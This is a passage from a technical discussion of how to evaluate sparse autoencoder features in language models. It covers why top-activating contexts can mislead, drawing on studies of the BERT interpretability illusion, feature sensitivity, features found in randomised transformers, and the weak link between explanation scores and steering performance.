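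The comparison deliberately puts the token-level features at a disadvantage, because the rewriting removed the words they had fired on. But it exposes a mistake that the coherence score can't prevent. A feature's top contexts may score well because they all describe a change of plan, even though the feature responds only to the word "wait".

### What the strongest contexts leave out

The top-k contexts are a small and unusual part of a feature's activity. In the results by activation decile, people recognised most features less easily from their weaker contexts. Ronge and colleagues found a more extreme case, in which a feature labelled as being about climate change fires on 97% of all tokens. In a sample of ten million tokens, its top ten contexts would make up about one millionth of its activations. Those ten could all be about climate change and score highly, even though the feature fires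 on almost every token. Reporting how often a feature fires, and scoring a sample of its weaker contexts separately, would reveal the problem.

The theme can also depend on which collection of text the examples come from. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues documented this in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), before researchers widely applied sparse autoencoders to language models. They read the ten sentences that most strongly activated individual neurons in BERT's final layer. For neuron 221, the top sentences from the website Quora were questions about the meaning of songs. On Wikipedia sentences, the same neuron seemed to respond to historical events or to an opening date. In novels, the top sentences described people taking out objects such as documents, a business card and a walkie-talkie.

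Each list looks coherent, but the three themes have little in common. Across four collections, Bolukbasi and colleagues counted an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron. They also compared neurons with random directions. Two annotators both saw a pattern in 80% of the lists for neurons and 82% of the lists for random directions, compared with 14% of lists of random sentences. People can therefore find a pattern in a direction's top contexts even if the direction wasn't trained to detect anything.

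"An Interpretability Illusion for BERT" attributes the illusion mainly to the geometry of BERT's embeddings. Each collection of text occupies its own region of the space, and sentences close together within a region tend to be similar. The sentences furthest along an arbitrary direction often lie close together, so they resemble each other whether or not the direction has a consistent meaning.

To test this explanation, Bolukbasi and colleagues compared distributions instead of averages. They computed the dot products between a neuron's top sentences, between those sentences and their nearest neighbours, and between those sentences and random ones. The top sentences of one neuron that annotators found meaningful were about as close to each other as to their nearest neighbours, while those of a neuron they found meaningless were no closer to each other than to random sentences. Across all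 the directions, the top-sentence distribution's average overlap with the nearest-neighbour distribution was 0.026 for meaningful cases and 0.010 for meaningless ones. Both values are tiny on a scale where 1 is complete overlap, but the difference between them is statistically clear.

This is close to a test of the coherence score itself, because BERT's sentence vectors have nearly equal lengths, so their dot products behave much like cosines. But the comparison uses BERT's own space, not an outside embedder. It supports the idea that people see patterns in texts that lie close together. The neurons' changing themes also show that such a pattern may hold in only one collection.

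The illusion is probably weaker for sparse features. A neuron has some activation value on every sentence, so any collection will have ten sentences that rank highest for it. A sparse feature is usually zero on text without its theme, so it may not activate strongly anywhere in a collection that lacks that theme. Researchers should therefore compare activation strengths as well as themes across collections.

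Merging the collections can still hide a theme. When Bolukbasi and colleagues compared pairs of collections, the ranges of their top ten activations overlapped in only 38% of cases. In the rest, all ten top sentences from one collection had higher activations than any from the other, so a merged top ten would have shown only one of the two themes.

A better approach is to take the top contexts from each collection separately and then compare the lists. Suppose ten contexts from each of three collections have an average cosine of 0.5 within each list and 0.05 between lists. All 30 contexts together then score (135 × 0.5 + 300 × 0.05)/435, or 0.19. The drop from 0.5 is a reason to read all three lists, but it doesn't prove that the theme has changed, since novels and encyclopaedias also differ in style.

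### Similar texts on which the feature doesn't fire

Even contexts from several collections show only where a feature fires. A feature may have ten top contexts about watermelons and ignore most other mentions of watermelons. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, measured how often this happens. They define a feature's sensitivity as the probability that it fires on text similar to its activating examples, and estimate it in four steps:

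1. Collect 15 short texts that activate the feature, ten of them the strongest and five sampled with a preference for strong activation.
2. Ask a language model to write ten new texts like them, without giving it any description of the feature.
3. Run the new texts through the original model and its autoencoder.
4. Record the share of new texts on which the feature fires.

Leaving out the description matters. If a feature failed to fire on texts written from a description, the description might be to blame.

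Tian and colleagues applied the method to a dictionary of about a million features for Gemma-2-2B. Of 1,347 features with an explanation score of at least 0.9, 82 fired on half or fewer of the new texts, and 23 fired on a fifth or fewer. With only ten texts per feature, some of the 82 may have fired so rarely by chance. A feature that fires on 80% of similar texts has about a 3% chance of firing on five or fewer out of ten, but less than a one in ten thousand chance of firing on two or fewer, so chance is unlikely to explain the 23.

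The new texts might have been bad imitations, so human raters compared individual texts with a feature's activating examples, without knowing where each text came from. They judged 79% of the generated texts that had failed to activate the feature to be indistinguishable from the examples, compared with 83% of texts that did activate it. Only one of the 62 failed texts seemed unrelated. The model may still have responded to a difference that the raters missed.

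The rates might not apply to the whole dictionary. Tian and colleagues sampled 10,000 features but kept 2,061, because many fired too rarely or stopped firing on shortened examples. The features they kept may be simpler than average.

Absorption is one known cause of low sensitivity. A general mathematics feature may fail to fire on algebra because a more specific algebra feature fires instead, which lets the autoencoder use one fewer active unit. The contexts where the mathematics feature fires can remain coherent even though they leave out a large part of its apparent subject. Larger dictionaries have more room for specific features, and average sensitivity fell from 0.92–0.94 in dictionaries of about 65,000 features to 0.85–0.87 in those of about a million. A feature that covers less should also have more similar contexts, so the same process that lowers a larger dictionary's sensitivity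 could raise its coherence.

Tian and colleagues compared sensitivity with explanation scores and didn't compute the coherence score. The only cosine they measured was between the decoder vectors of different features. A feature with a high coherence score can still have low sensitivity, because the score uses only text on which the feature fires. It is unknown how many such features there are.

### From a theme to the model's behaviour

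Even if a feature passes all these checks, so that its contexts share one theme, the theme is more than a repeated string, and the feature fires reliably on new examples, the model may not have learned the theme or use it.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested the claim about learning in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They took Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and replaced the trained weights with random numbers of similar size. They also randomised the token embeddings in one version and kept the trained ones in another. They then trained a new autoencoder on each model's activations and asked a language model to explain 100 features from each autoencoder.

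They scored the explanations mainly by fuzzing, the test with marked tokens described earlier. For the largest model, the results for the trained and randomised versions overlapped. The gap was wider for smaller models. This is consistent with an earlier result by Bricken and colleagues, who found that explanation scores separated trained from random one-layer models.

Autoencoders can find easily explained features in a model with random weights because its layers preserve some structure in the text. Each time the word "Paris" occurs, the model starts from the same token vector, and the random layers transform it in much the same way. An autoencoder can therefore learn a feature for "Paris" from an untrained model. In a control, Heap and colleagues removed this structure by giving each token a fresh random vector every time it occurred, and explanation scores fell to near chance.

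Randomising the model and then training a dictionary on it shows what the model's own training adds. The random encoders and frozen decoders in earlier comparisons, in which the model is trained and some or all of the dictionary is random, show what the dictionary's training adds.

The features did differ in how many tokens they covered. Heap and colleagues measured this with the entropy of a feature's activation over tokens:

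$$H = -\sum_t p_t \ln p_t$$

Here $p_t$ is the share of the feature's total activation, in its strongest examples, that falls on token $t$. A feature that fires on only one token has an entropy of 0, and one that fires equally on ten tokens has an entropy of ln 10, or about 2.3. The average entropy rose towards the later layers in trained models, but in randomised models it tended to be lower and didn't rise in the same way. The randomised models' features therefore remained tied to one or a few tokens.

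Heap and colleagues measured explanation scores, not the similarity of contexts. The cosine similarity they report compares a model activation with the autoencoder's reconstruction of it. But the coherence score could be even easier to inflate. If a researcher embeds only the activating tokens, a feature that activates on only one token scores 1 whether the model is trained or random. Randomised models could then score higher than trained ones, because more of their features depend on one token. With longer windows, a feature for "Paris" should score about as high as random windows that contain "Paris". Nobody seems to have tested either prediction. Until someone does, a high average coherence score is weak evidence that a model has learned the themes in its features.

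The coherence score doesn't show whether the model uses a theme. Ronge and colleagues adopt a definition from the philosopher Timo Freiesleben under which part of a model represents a concept only if that part becomes active when the concept is present in the input, and changing it changes the concept's role in the output. The score doesn't establish either condition, because it only compares texts on which the feature is already active.

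Researchers usually test a feature's effect on the output by steering, which means adding a multiple of the feature's decoder vector to the model's activations while it generates text. A feature with a clear theme can still have an unpredictable effect. Ronge and colleagues steered Llama with a tennis feature while it completed a sentence about its favourite sport. The completion was about baseball without steering, soccer with weak steering, and tennis only with stronger steering.

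Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, looked for a general relationship between interpretability and steering performance. They trained 90 dictionaries on three language models, using five types of autoencoder at six levels of sparsity. They measured interpretability with an explanation score. To measure steering, a judge rated whether the output expressed the intended concept, followed the user's instruction and read fluently. The steering score is the harmonic mean of these three ratings, so one very low rating pulls it down sharply.

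Kendall's tau between the two rankings of the dictionaries was 0.30, with a 95% interval from 0.16 to 0.42. Tau is 1 when every pair of dictionaries is in the same order on both measures, 0 when as many pairs are in the same order as are reversed, and −1 when every pair is reversed. If there are no ties, a tau of 0.30 means that the dictionary with the higher explanation score also steers better in about 65% of pairs.

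The relationship between explanation scores and steering depended on sparsity. Among the 15 dictionaries with about 50 active features per token, tau was 0.54. Among those with about 520, it was −0.22, which is compatible with no relationship. Many features barely affect the output, so Wang, Hu and colleagues also selected the features that most changed how concentrated the model's next-token predictions were. These features steered much better, but the relationship disappeared.

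The 90 data points are averages over whole dictionaries, so even the value of 0.30 doesn't show that a feature with a better explanation steers better than another feature in the same dictionary. The study didn't measure coherence scores, but it gives a reason for caution about them. A description of what activates a feature predicts steering poorly even when it predicts the activations accurately, and similarity between the activating texts is less specific than such a description.

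The studies that did use cosines found a closer link with effects, but neither shows that a high coherence score identifies the individual features on which a language model's behaviour depends. In their ablations, Liu and Deng compared features by the tokens they promote, not by the contexts in which they activate. The MonoSemanticity score does compare activating inputs, but the effect it predicted was on a classifier trained on the features, not on the original model.
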